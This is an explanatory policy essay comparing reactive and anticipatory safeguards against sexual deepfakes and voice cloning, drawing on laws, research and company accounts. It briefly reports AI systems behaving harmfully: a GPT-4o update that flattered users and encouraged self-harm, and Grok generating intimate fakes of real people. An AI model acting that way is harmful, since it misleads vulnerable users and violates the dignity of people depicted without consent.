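# Acting Before or After the Harm: Safeguards for Deepfakes, Intimate Imagery and Voice Cloning

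## What counts as a safeguard, and how a lag is measured

A deepfake is an image, video or recording in which an AI system shows a real person doing or saying something that person never did. The word comes from the username of a Reddit member who, in 2017, used early software of this kind to put women into pornography without their consent. Campaigners and lawyers call such material non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), a term that also covers real photographs. Since 2017 the public has gained image generators that work from a written description, apps that turn an ordinary photo into a fake nude, and software that copies a voice from a short recording. Each time, makers and governments could wait for abuse to appear and then add protections, forecast the abuse and act first, or use the months before a new ability spread to prepare defences. Choosing between these policies means comparing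 dates, which are misleading unless the reader knows what the technology does, who can still change it after release, and which two events the lag is measured between.

### How the tools work

Face swapping came first. The user supplies a video and pictures of someone who does not appear in it, and the program replaces the original face with that person's. Early programs mostly relied on generative adversarial networks, which train two neural networks against each other. In *Protecting Consumers from Artificial Intelligence Enabled Fraud and Scams*, written testimony to a US Senate committee, the image forensics researcher Farid (2024) explained that a generator starts from random pixels and produces an image, which a discriminator compares with a store of real faces. The generator uses the result to try again, until the discriminator can no longer separate fake from real. The first users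 needed technical expertise and many pictures. Farid told the senators that inserting a person into intimate imagery once took thousands of photographs and now takes one.

A text-to-image model generates a picture from a written description. Most current models use diffusion. During training, the developer corrupts billions of captioned pictures step by step until only visual noise remains, and the model learns to reverse the corruption. To make a new picture, the model starts with noise and removes it, guided by the user's description. Writing a description takes no skill, but a general model has no information about a particular private person. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples, adds that information. It was expensive and hard to control until about 2024. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, found that it could now take as few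 as 20 images and around 15 minutes on a consumer-grade computer.

Nudify apps remove even that step. The user uploads one photo of a clothed person and receives a fake nude within minutes. An app's output depends on its model's training data. Mahr (2026), in *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power*, describes an early app, now defunct, whose developers trained it only on images of women, so it could not produce a realistic nude of a man.

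As the skill requirement fell, the range of targets widened. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected 24,105 sexual fakes that users of an anonymous message board had posted over 41 days. People who were not celebrities made up 55.8% of the targets, compared with 4.7% in earlier studies. The two figures are not fully comparable because one of the sites in the earlier studies allowed only celebrities as targets, so some of the increase probably reflects the venue. An increase is still consistent with Farid's account, since anyone with a photo online is exposed if one photo is enough to make a fake.

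Voice cloning uses a recording of a speaker to produce chosen words in that speaker's voice. *Voice Cloning* (Azzuni and El Saddik, 2025) divides the underlying speech system into three parts, which analyse the text, predict the rhythm, intonation and timbre of the speech, and turn that prediction into sound. One way to give the system a particular voice is to fine-tune it on up to five minutes of that person's speech. The other, called zero-shot, leaves the model unchanged and uses a separate component to extract the character of the voice from a short clip. Both methods existed by 2018, when *Neural Voice Cloning with a Few Samples* reported that fine-tuning a whole model took between half a minute and five minutes per voice and extraction took a few seconds. Both improved with more audio. Farid put the recording needed in 2024 at about 30 seconds, and *MimicLM* (2026), a research paper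 on voice imitation, reports three seconds.

### What a maker can still change after release

A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and users reach it through a website or a programming interface. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) treats access as a spectrum with several intermediate forms, but the main distinction for safeguards is whether users can download the model.

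The provider of a hosted model sees every request and can update its filters, watch for misuse, close an account or withdraw the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses two OpenAI releases to show how open-weight models differ. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to the hosted model GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. OpenAI can make that model harder to get by no longer offering the files, but it cannot monitor the copies people already hold and has no reliable way to stop them using or sharing those copies. Users can switch off any filter that comes with the files, and with enough further training they can also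 undo the safeguards inside the model. The paper concludes that developers can at best make harmful fine-tuning onerous.

Hosting does not make a model safe. Louk (2026), in *Deepfakes, Real Enforcement Challenges*, notes that users get round the guardrails of hosted systems, and that Grok, the hosted image generator from Elon Musk's xAI, produced intimate fakes on a large scale, although the company denied any intent to allow them. A company that hosts its model can correct a mistake, but may do so late or badly. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) weighs the benefits of open release, such as research by people outside the company, against the fact that nobody can recall the weights.

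A hosted provider can wait and respond. The maker of an open-weight model has to put nearly all its safeguards in place before releasing the files, and any later response falls to others. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes the burden as moving upstream to the training data and outward to the wider ecosystem. Casper and colleagues recommend, among other methods, giving limited access first and watching how people use the model. This gains the developer some time, since it can still change its plans at that stage.

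### Where a safeguard can sit

A safeguard is any measure, technical or not, that makes a harmful use harder, rarer or easier to undo, whether or not it comes from the model's maker. In *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) drew on more than a hundred sources to map the technologies behind AI-generated intimate imagery, and found 11 kinds, which play five roles. The table pairs each with a possible safeguard. Most of these examples come from their paper or from Farid's testimony.

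| Role | Kind of technology | Example of a safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | Training datasets | Removing sexual images before training |
| Creation | Generative models | Training that makes harmful fine-tuning harder |
| Creation | Apps and other interfaces | Filters on requests and results; identity checks |
| Distribution | Sites and channels where images circulate | Removal on request; blocking copies of known images |
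| Discovery | Communities that teach people to make deepfakes | Bans by the platforms that house them |
| Discovery | Search engines | Warnings, and results that lead away from the tools |
| Discovery | Advertising platforms | Refusing advertisements for nudify apps |
| Discovery | App stores | Removing the apps |
| Infrastructure | Developer platforms that store models and code | Rules against models of real people |
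| Infrastructure | Critical services such as hosting, domain names and sign-in | Ending service |
| Monetisation | Payment processors | Refusing to handle the sellers' payments |

Law has no row because it acts on the other safeguards or on people. Ding and colleagues read 63 US state laws enacted by May 2026. Most punish the individual who makes, requests or shares an image, and only five explicitly address companies or technologies on the map. Ding and colleagues argue that measures at scattered points, without a common picture of the whole, lead to a "reactive cycle of whack-a-mole", in which one app disappears and another takes its place. Their map shows gaps but does not rank the points by effect. They say that researchers have yet to study how a change at one point affects the rest, and that nobody outside the nudify apps knows which models the apps use. A fix to a model may therefore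 reach many apps or none.

The map also leaves out voice. Its creation row applies fairly well to voice cloning, since an app can demand proof that the speaker has agreed. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* found that four of six products did not take such basic steps, and NBC Miami reported that users of those four only had to tick a box claiming permission. The distribution row applies poorly because, as *The Deepfakes We Missed* (2026) points out, voice fraud happens in live phone conversations, so there is often no time to analyse the audio and no uploaded file for a website to remove.

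The safeguards that help depend on the kind of harm. A watermark identifying a recording as synthetic could stop a fraud that relies on the victim believing the recording is real, but watermarking does much less for the subject of a fake nude. Mahr argues that the wrong lies in making and circulating the image without consent, whether or not viewers believe it, and Louk counts humiliation and financial cost among the harms of obvious fakes.

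### Measuring the lag

The general complaint that rules are slow is usually called the pacing problem, a name given by the legal scholar Gary Marchant. In ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018), Marchant described it as technology outpacing governance and regulation. Measuring the lag requires a defined start and end point.

Two starting points are in common use. The lag from capability runs from the day the public can use a tool to the day a given safeguard takes effect. The lag from harm starts at the first documented misuse and ends at the same point. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) is about robots and work, but its rule for the end point is useful. Under that rule, a lag ends with an enforceable obligation or the opening of a formal regulatory review, but not with a public statement or a preliminary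 consultation. For deepfakes it makes sense to be stricter and count only measures in effect, because an open investigation does not yet block or remove anything.

Even so, a lag can be measured to at least four end points: the developer's fix, a platform's rule, a law taking effect, or the first enforcement of that law. An invented case, set in the 2030s so that it isn't mistaken for a real one, shows how much the lag depends on this choice.

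Suppose researchers publish a method for placing a real face in a new image on 1 January 2031. A company opens a hosted tool based on the method to the public on 1 January 2032. On 1 July 2032 a newspaper documents the first misuse. The company switches on a filter on 1 August 2032, and a large social network's ban takes effect on 1 January 2033. A law comes into force on 1 July 2034, and prosecutors bring the first case under it on 1 July 2035.

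| Months from | Developer's fix | Platform rule | Law in force | First enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research demonstration | 19 | 24 | 42 | 54 |
| Public availability (lag from capability) | 7 | 12 | 30 | 42 |
| First documented misuse (lag from harm) | 1 | 6 | 24 | 36 |

The company could truthfully report a response within a month, and a critic could truthfully put the lag at four and a half years. The critic counts from the demonstration, on the view that anyone could have foreseen the abuse, and does not consider the problem answered until there is a prosecution.

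In every column the second and third rows differ by six months, the time the abuse took to surface. That interval depends on when journalists, victims or investigators notice the abuse, and a longer one makes the response look faster. Had the newspaper found the story a year later, the law's lag from harm would have dropped from 24 months to 12, but anyone whose image was abused in the meantime would have waited just as long for the law. Real records have the same weakness. *The Deepfakes We Missed* dates harms from FBI complaint reports, the Internet Watch Foundation's monitoring of child abuse imagery, the AI Incident Database, victim surveys and documented cases, all of which depend on somebody noticing and reporting the harm. Farid adds that many people may not know that they are victims of NCII. A lag from harm should therefore be treated as a minimum.

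Coverage is separate from speed. Liu warns that a government may respond quickly to the part of a problem it can see and still lag badly on the rest. In the invented case, if a second company released an open-weight model with the same ability in 2033, the first company's one-month fix would not cover it.

### Reactive and anticipatory safeguarding

Reactive safeguarding adds a measure after somebody has documented a harm, so its lag from harm is always positive. Anticipatory safeguarding adds the measure before release, or at least before anyone has documented a harm, based on a forecast. If the harm surfaces anyway, the lag is negative. If it never surfaces, which is the best outcome, there is no lag to calculate. A list of measured lags will therefore contain many late responses and few successful forecasts, whatever the true proportion.

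The same measure can be reactive to one harm and anticipatory to another. The hypothetical 2034 law came two years after the image tool was first abused. If a video tool with similar dangers opened to the public in January 2035, the law would already have been in force for six months.

The US Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, prohibits publishing intimate images without consent and requires platforms to remove an image within 48 hours of a report. People were sharing such images long before generative AI, so the Act came late for that harm. But it covers both authentic and computer-generated images, whatever software made them, so it also applies to images from future generators.

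State laws differ on whether harm must occur before the law applies. Ding and colleagues compare a Tennessee law against software designed to produce such material with an Arkansas law that lets the attorney general sue the developer of an image generator that someone has used for deepfakes, if the developer had no reasonable safeguards. An app built for that purpose that nobody has used yet might be covered by the Tennessee law but not the Arkansas one. The Arkansas law allows a suit only after a misuse, but it gives a developer who reads it before launch a reason to add safeguards early.

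## The case for acting once a harm has appeared

The Arkansas law lets the state sue only after someone has misused an image generator. Many writers on technology policy think governments should generally act only after harm appears, and the policy analyst Adam Thierer defends this idea in his book *Permissionless Innovation* (2016). The title refers to a default under which people may try out new technologies without asking officials first, and society deals with problems if they develop. The opposite default is the precautionary principle, which Thierer describes as restricting an innovation until its developers can prove it harmless. Permissionless innovation still allows regulation, but it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict a technology in advance, and Thierer expects that person to produce a rigorous comparison of benefits and costs.

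### Why early rules miss

To avoid a technology's bad effects, a society has to know about them while it can still change the technology. David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology policy, argued in a 1980 book that this is seldom possible. A new technology is easy to control, but nobody knows enough about its consequences to say what needs controlling. By the time the consequences are plain, the technology is part of economic and social life, and changing it is slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, attributes this later difficulty to groups that have formed around the technology and want it to continue.

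The case for waiting rests on the first half of Collingridge's dilemma: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." People who favour early action rely on the second half. Thierer quotes the passage in the Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018), and complains that scholars who want "upstream" control rarely provide a detailed plan for it.

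OpenAI's early experience with language models shows how a forecast can misdirect a safeguard. When the company gave developers access to GPT-3 in 2020, it worried especially about political influence operations. Because human propagandists had often written long misleading articles, it capped the length of the text the model would produce. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (OpenAI, 2022) reports that a pilot study found the caps made little difference to violations of the company's rules, and that staff had come to suspect short posts promoting misleading content were the greater risk. OpenAI had also stopped hundreds of actors from misusing the model, many for purposes it had not expected to be common, such as spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

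Some forecasts about deepfakes also went wrong. In *The Deepfake Challenge*, a study for the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre, Ball (2024) recalls that many experts confidently expected AI-made political misinformation to make 2024 a landmark year. Yet when Donald Trump survived an assassination attempt and Joe Biden withdrew from the presidential race that summer, most of the false material online was still ordinary lies and rumours spread by people. Ball concludes that the harms of synthetic content have generally been smaller than experts predicted in 2022. That conclusion could soon be outdated, however. The study reports that deepfakes accounted for only 2.6% of online fraud incidents in 2023, but that was up from 0.2% in 2022.

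A forecaster can also predict the right harm but be wrong about where it will appear. Researchers had long known that people could use image generators for sexual harassment. According to Lawfare, a site on law and national security, they assumed that the pictures would come mainly from open-source models and stay in hidden parts of the internet. But Grok's users made them on X, a mainstream social network.

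### Why documented harm makes better law

In the Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), Thierer concludes from this uncertainty that precautionary rules restrict activities that would never have caused trouble and miss harms that nobody anticipated. If a legislature had banned face-swapped video in 2018, for example, the law could have covered film studios' visual effects but not nudify apps, which work on still photos. Such mistakes tend to last. Thierer cites a 2017 Deloitte survey which found that US agencies had never updated 68% of federal regulations.

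Groups concerned with free speech add that a poorly written deepfake law restricts expression as well as products. The Regulatory Review's *Reckoning With the Rise of Deepfakes* (2025) reports that critics fear for satire and political speech, and a federal judge has already struck down a California law on AI-made political content. Inserra (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, objects that the NO FAKES Act, a federal bill aimed at deepfakes, covers much lawful speech. Another Cato scholar, Jennifer Huddleston, advises legislators in The Politic's *Death by a Thousand Cuts in the AI Revolution* to look at existing laws before passing new ones.

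Once a harm has been documented, legislators can define the conduct that caused it. Ball favours laws that punish people who distribute malicious deepfakes over laws that require developers and platforms to prevent them, because courts can more easily enforce a remedy for a demonstrated harm. Preventive rules may also require something engineers cannot yet do. Ball gives the example of mandatory watermarks and warns that such mandates create "the illusion of safety but not the reality of it".

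The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, makes a similar case against singling out the tool. It published *Blame Lawmakers, Not AI, for Failing to Prevent the Fake Explicit Images* in January 2024, after fake pictures of a famous singer had drawn millions of shares. It pointed out that people were circulating stolen nude photographs long before AI, and that mainstream AI services already prohibited such images. It proposed making it a federal crime to distribute intimate images without consent, including computer-generated ones. In *Ten Ways Policymakers Should Respond to the Grok Bikini Fiasco* (2026), ITIF asked for rules that treat similar harms alike however people produce them. But it would hold an AI service responsible if its chatbot itself generated and publicly posted an illegal image.

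ITIF called sexual deepfakes "neither new nor unexpected" and blames slow legislators for the gap in protection. Its argument therefore does not depend on the harm being unforeseeable. It is also compatible with passing a law early, provided the law punishes conduct and does not restrict the technology.

Documented harm may also make it easier to win legislators' votes. According to Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019–Present*, 46 states had enacted laws on sexual deepfakes by 9 January 2026, and 28 had enacted laws on political ones. The difference fits the claim that legislators agree more readily about a harm with identifiable victims, although constitutional protection of political speech probably explains part of it.

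Even people who prefer to wait for a harm to appear disagree about how much new law a government then needs. Rothman (2026), in *Grammarly Lawsuit Shows Existing Laws Can Combat Deepfakes*, argues that people calling for new statutes overlook the breadth of existing protections. Ball found serious gaps in state law. Some states recognised no right of privacy or no right to control the use of one's identity, some protected only public figures, and some did not cover voices. Many allowed a suit only over commercial misuse, which would not cover someone who makes a fake nude of a classmate for amusement. Remedies after the fact require a law that already applies when the harm occurs, so waiting works better where general laws have fewer of these gaps.

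### Gradual release as a way to learn

AI companies make their own version of this argument. OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment, which means releasing a system in stages, studying how people use it and adjusting the safeguards before letting more people in. *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) describes the staged release of OpenAI's image generator. In March 2022, 200 artists, researchers and trusted users had access. OpenAI was adding 1,000 people a week by April, opened a paid beta to more than a million in June, and dropped the waiting list in September, when 1.5 million people were making over two million images a day. OpenAI says that in those months it made its filters better at rejecting sexual and violent requests and built new ways to detect misuse.

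OpenAI both tightened and loosened its rules. A notice on its user forum, *New DALL-E content sharing policy*, announced that users could now share realistic faces on social media because DALL·E would reject uploaded photos containing realistic faces and refuse to depict any public figure. When OpenAI let GPT-4o generate images in ChatGPT in March 2025, it relaxed the rule on public figures and let them opt out instead. Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, explained in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* that the company was replacing blanket refusals with rules aimed at real-world harm. In her view, refusing requests such as making a person in a picture heavier had implied that being heavy was offensive. Jang kept stricter rules for minors, and wrote of the other policies that "updating them based on real-world feedback isn't failure".

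These are a company's accounts of its own product, and they include no figures for abuse before and after each change. Trusted artists are also unlikely to behave like the people who will later try to abuse the tool, so the early stages reveal less about abuse than about ordinary use. Even a small group of users can make pictures of anyone.

Gradual release also involves more foresight than the phrase "learning from use" suggests. OpenAI analyses risks before it deploys a model, and its *How we think about safety and alignment* puts the best time to act "before risks fully materialize". The same document attributes the company's decision in 2019 to withhold its language model GPT-2 at first to an older, more cautious way of thinking. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, disputes this account and regards the staged release of GPT-2 as an early use of the same gradual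 approach, according to Wccftech's *Former OpenAI Policy Lead Accuses The Company Of Altering Its AI Safety*. If he is right, a company can release a model gradually and still begin with tight restrictions that it loosens as evidence comes in.

### What has to be true for waiting to work

Anyone who prefers to wait for a harm before acting assumes that people will notice it quickly, that someone can repair it, and that the maker can still change the product and has a reason to do so. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the delay hurts someone, usually a person who never used the technology.

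A provider cannot respond to abuse that nobody has reported or detected. Biometric Update's *Deepfakes are testing the limits of American governance* objects that laws which apply after the harm leave victims to discover the violation themselves, often too late. Meanwhile, a victim may lose a job or friends without knowing why. Companies reply that monitoring finds misuse that nobody predicted, as OpenAI's did. That is true for hosted models, whose providers see the requests. But OpenAI admits that it was slower to act on some misuse where it had no clear policy.

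The harm from a sexual deepfake is harder to repair than a theft, because a bank may be able to return stolen money but a court cannot make people forget a picture. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US foreign policy think tank, lists depression, post-traumatic stress, self-harm and suicide among the effects on survivors of AI-generated intimate images. Thierer accepts precaution for some kinds of harm, but it is unclear whether sexual deepfakes are among them. Thierer's 2016 book reserves precaution for threats that are tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic, and a table in it places "psychic" harm among the kinds that generally do not justify it. A fake nude fails that test, although the harm is immediate and often irreversible. Thierer's 2022 essay joins a similar list with "or", so a harm with one of those features might qualify. Thierer does not apply either test to sexual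 deepfakes.

The usual reply is that damages and prosecution compensate some victims and deter other abusers, and that people adapt. ITIF suggests that some of the shock and stigma may fade as synthetic images become familiar, though it still wants abusers held to account. Even if that is right, it would do little to help people targeted before attitudes change. ITIF also concedes that police may never identify an anonymous distributor.

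The third assumption, that the maker can still change the product, connects the argument to Collingridge's own remedy, which was to prefer technologies that people can correct after a mistake. A hosted model with a responsive provider comes close to that ideal. An open-weight model does not, and OpenAI says its 2022 lessons are most relevant to companies that provide access through an interface. Even a hosted fix can fall short. After xAI announced new controls on Grok, a researcher in a discussion published by Lawfare said that many cases of nudification were still occurring, and that model providers had no reliable technical means of preventing them. While engineers look for one, the people in the pictures bear the cost. ITIF concedes that nobody can uninvent the capability. It would respond by encouraging payment processors, advertisers and hosting companies to refuse service to nudify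 apps, so that the tools become hard to run as a business. (Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology*, share the doubts about prediction but want society to build resilience in advance.)

The remaining consideration is the maker's motive to add safeguards. ITIF expects advertisers, users and business partners to abandon services that ignore public concern, and says voluntary safeguards often adapt faster than regulation. OpenAI adds a commercial reason, since its customers strongly preferred a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, which was less likely to produce harmful output. But OpenAI also recognises that what benefits a user may harm society, and sexual deepfakes are an extreme case because the person harmed is not the customer. Radzat-Lockwood (2026), writing about Grok in a law review, considers market pressure an unreliable deterrent, and says xAI had put image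 generation behind a paywall without meaningfully restricting what paying users could do to a real person's picture.

A nudify app's owner has even less reason to change, since the abuse is what customers pay for. Criminal laws against distributing intimate images do not cover the owner unless the owner also distributes them, and most states were slow to apply these laws even to distributors of deepfakes. In January 2024, six years after the first deepfakes appeared on Reddit, ITIF counted 48 states with laws against sharing intimate images, but only about a dozen had extended them to computer-generated ones.

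## The case for acting before release

People who want safeguards before release think victims of sexual deepfakes could have had protection sooner, since the abuse was predictable and engineers already knew some of the remedies. The case for building safeguards into image and voice tools does not need the precautionary principle as Thierer describes it, which is the most demanding version, though critics tend to equate the two.

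### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle comes from environmental and health policy. Regulators long disregarded signs that asbestos damaged the lungs because nobody had proved the link. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* recounts that the proof often came too late to prevent severe harm. The best-known weak version of the principle, in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, bars governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage from using scientific uncertainty as a reason to delay cost-effective measures.

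The strong version of the precautionary principle came out of the 1998 Wingspread conference, whose 32 participants included scientists, lawyers and activists. Their statement, in SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if the science of cause and effect is incomplete, and places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

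Critics of the precautionary principle say it is empty if read weakly and irrational if read strongly, as Steel explains in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes the case against the strong reading in *Precautions & nature*. Regulation carries its own risks, he argues, so a principle that forbids risky steps also forbids the regulation it demands. For instance, a rule that kept all image models from the public until their makers proved them harmless might hold back software that detects abuse. Julie Inman Grant, Australia's eSafety Commissioner, expects advanced AI to make such detection more accurate, according to FST's *eSafety Commissioner issues recommendations to limit harms of generative AI*.

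Defenders of the precautionary principle answer that Sunstein attacks a version that any risk would trigger, while most versions apply only to severe dangers. They also deny that acting and failing to act usually carry equal risks. Steel responds to the charge that the principle is empty by arguing that even its weak version limits which decision rules a government may use.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner offers a stricter test. He defends maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but only when nobody can estimate the probabilities, the decision-makers care little for gains above the guaranteed minimum, the rejected options have unacceptable outcomes, and the threat is realistic. A ban on image generators fails the second condition because many people value them. A block on undressing a stranger's photo comes closer to passing because people would lose much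 less.

Sexual deepfakes don't meet Gardiner's first condition, that the probability of harm is unknown, and this strengthens the case for early action. If a tool can make a realistic nude of any person, people will probably abuse it. The harm principle already lets governments restrict liberty to prevent a probable, severe harm to people who never accepted the risk, provided the restriction is proportionate. Precaution extends that principle to harms of unknown probability. One can therefore reject the Wingspread statement entirely and still want safeguards before release.

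### Four steps to early action

Some philosophers think harm that nobody can reverse or fully compensate deserves special precaution. A sexual fake that has circulated among someone's classmates or colleagues fits that description better than most harms from software. Who bears the risk also matters. Simon Caney, writing about climate change, objects that the affluent gain from taking the risk while poorer people bear it. A similar objection applies to image generators, since developers and users benefit while the people in the pictures never chose to take part. The case for precaution is weaker when the loss is only money, as in much voice fraud.

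Nobody can recall model weights or training data once people have downloaded them. LAION-5B, a public collection of captioned images from the web, appeared in March 2022. A researcher found child sexual abuse material in it in December 2023, and its publishers released a cleaned version in August 2024. By then developers had trained many models on the original, including early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, and people still use those models. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) recounts this history and what happened when Civitai, a site for sharing customised models, banned models of real people in May 2025. Users archived more than 5,000 of the banned models and uploaded them elsewhere, and some stayed available for nearly five months despite repeated requests for removal.

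Acting early also requires predicting misuse, and it is easy to predict that some people will use the next realistic generator to make sexual content. People quickly did so with face swapping after 2017 and image generators after 2022, mostly targeting women and girls. Kamachee and colleagues see the pattern repeating with video generators.

The last step in the argument compares the places where someone could intervene. A handful of developers release the powerful models, a few sites distribute them, and many more people modify them, build apps on them and post the results. A developer can apply a safeguard once, before the model is copied, while each image has to be removed from each site. Thorn, a US nonprofit that builds technology against child sexual abuse, describes the hotlines and police who do this work as already swamped with reports. The claim that prevention takes less effort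 rests on this difference in numbers. It is plausible, but it leaves out the burden that safeguards place on legitimate users.

### Foreseeability as a claim about responsibility

Kamachee and colleagues use the known pattern to criticize particular companies. In a paper first published in December 2025 and since revised, they conclude that a developer "foreseeably" contributes to harm it could have reduced if it trains a realistic video model without effectively filtering sexual material out of the data, omits adequate safeguards after training, and then releases the weights. They add that distribution sites amplify the harm if they do not look for and remove models designed for intimate fakes.

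The charge can apply even if the developer never wanted the abuse or thought about it, as long as a competent developer would have expected it. It also doesn't require that the missing safeguard would have stopped all abuse. A critic could still deny that a known measure would have helped, or that the developer could afford it. To show that such measures help, Kamachee and colleagues rely partly on a comparison in which an image model trained on filtered data attracted far less sexual use than related models, though they allow that other differences between the models may have contributed.

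A more basic objection is that the abuser makes the image and so should answer for it, just as nobody blames the makers of Photoshop for a faked nude. But faking a nude in Photoshop took considerable time and skill, and a modern generator supplies the skill. Holding the developer partly responsible also doesn't make the abuser any less guilty. The Arkansas law takes a similar approach and exempts developers that had reasonable safeguards.

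Regulators still need a standard for what counts as foreseeable. Katzman, Dillahunt and Green (2025), in *Anticipation Is More Than Prediction*, note that the White House's AI Bill of Rights and other policies use the phrase "reasonably foreseeable" without defining it. They propose that regulators examine how the team worked: which methods it used to look for harms, whom it consulted and what it did with what it learned. Regulators could check this from documents. However, a team that followed every step and still missed a harm would probably escape liability, and Katzman, Dillahunt and Green themselves warn that some companies will treat the exercise as paperwork.

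### Governing a technology while it can still change

David Guston, a political scientist at Arizona State University, developed anticipatory governance as a response to Collingridge's dilemma while studying nanotechnology. *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (Guston, 2010) defines it as a capacity spread through society to manage new technologies "while such management is still possible". Its practitioners consider several plausible futures and build the ability to respond to them, rather than trying to predict what will happen. They also look for options between "doing" and "banning", such as licences, liability, testing and codes of conduct.

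Guston's centre combined three activities. The first was foresight, which meant writing scenarios and discussing them with the scientists concerned. One workshop, on a device for detecting disease before symptoms appear, led the laboratory to change its research focus. The second was public engagement, for example a 2008 citizens' forum held in six places across the United States. The third was integration, which placed social scientists in laboratories and sometimes led researchers there to change their practice. These results are evidence that early discussion can redirect research, but not that it prevented any harm, which would be difficult to establish for a technology still mostly in the laboratory.

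The most widely used version of the related idea of responsible innovation comes from a 2013 article by Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten. They ask innovators to anticipate effects, examine their own assumptions, include outsiders early, and remain able to change direction. They drew on a British geoengineering project whose funders made a field trial conditional on an independent panel's review. For an image generator, including outsiders would mean consulting victims of image abuse before launch. Changing direction after release is harder for the maker of an open-weight model.

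Safety by design turns these ideas into advice for companies. Australia's regulator, eSafety, began work on it in 2018, and its *Safety by Design* (2019) makes user safety a basic consideration in designing an online service. Its three principles are that providers are responsible for safety, users should have power and autonomy, and companies should be transparent and accountable. Computerworld's *eSafety launches 'Safety by Design' principles* reports that Inman Grant complained at the launch that companies too often act "after the damage has been done". Yet Inman Grant announced the regulator's specific advice on generative AI in the same month that the office received its first reports of sexually explicit content generated by students, according to eSafety's *New industry recommendations to curb harms of generative AI*.

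Thorn and the responsible-technology nonprofit All Tech Is Human adapted the idea for AI developers. Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024) sets out measures for developing, deploying and maintaining a model. In Marketplace's *Rethinking the lifecycle of AI when it comes to deepfakes and kids*, Thorn's Rebecca Portnoff credited the Australian regulator with the original framework and described the new principles as more specific. The principles cover sexual harm to children, so a company can follow them fully and still do little about fakes of adults.

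### What developers would have to do

Before release, a developer would test how easily its model produces abusive material. For a hosted model, testers can type requests and inspect the results, since an abuser would have the same access. This isn't enough for an open-weight model, because people can retrain it at home. Testers also have to try fine-tuning it to produce abusive material. Kamachee and colleagues examined ten developers of popular open-weight video models, and none reported doing this.

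Developers can act even earlier by filtering the training data. Under the version that Meta (2024) adopted from Thorn, companies commit to keeping child sexual abuse material out of their datasets. Kamachee and colleagues want developers of realistic video models to remove sexual material more broadly, so that anyone who wants a model to generate it has to fine-tune the model first. Developers can also try to suppress this ability after training, a technique called machine unlearning, but users can partly undo most current methods.

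Consent checks suit voice cloning best. A company can ask the speaker to read a sentence it supplies, then check that recording against the sample to be cloned, so a clip taken from social media is not enough.

Staged access resembles OpenAI's gradual release but has a different purpose for open-weight models. The developer starts with a closed trial, may then let outsiders fine-tune the model through a service it controls, and publishes the weights only after fixing the problems it has found. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that this burdens small companies and academics more than large firms. Their point gives some support to Turner and Hartzell's complaint in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (2004) that the Wingspread statement leaves open who must bear the cost of precaution.

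Katzman and colleagues say developers should consider stopping work on a system or not deploying it if the risk remains too high. Users cannot undo that decision, but it gives up all the system's benefits, and a rival may release something similar. Developers still need to correct problems after release. eSafety (2024) asks companies to keep watching for unanticipated harms after deployment, and Katzman and colleagues want a plan for responding to them.

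### If the forecast is wrong

OpenAI's cap on the length of GPT-3's output failed because the company forecast the wrong kind of misuse. Guston would reply that anticipation is not meant to be prediction, and that a developer who prepares for several kinds of misuse depends less on any one guess. This is a fair answer for broad safeguards. The researchers who expected abusive images to come from open models rather than Grok were wrong about the source but right about the harm, and a block on undressing real people would have been useful for both kinds of model. Sexual deepfakes are an easy case for early action because this kind of misuse has hardly changed since 2017. Developers have much less to go on when a capability has no such history.

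Katzman and colleagues point out that if a team foresees a harm and prevents it, the forecast looks wrong, so they would judge the team by its process. But a careful process can produce a needless safeguard as well as an effective one, and in both cases the harm doesn't occur. Comparing similar models released with and without a safeguard gives better evidence, where such pairs exist.

### If rivals do not comply

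A careful developer may lose users to a careless one. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, appears to have gone back to training on sexual images after users complained about a filtered version. Thorn lists eleven companies that committed to its principles, including Civitai, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Stability AI, but not xAI. Civitai later banned models of real people, which the principles did not require for adults, after new regulation and pressure from payment processors.

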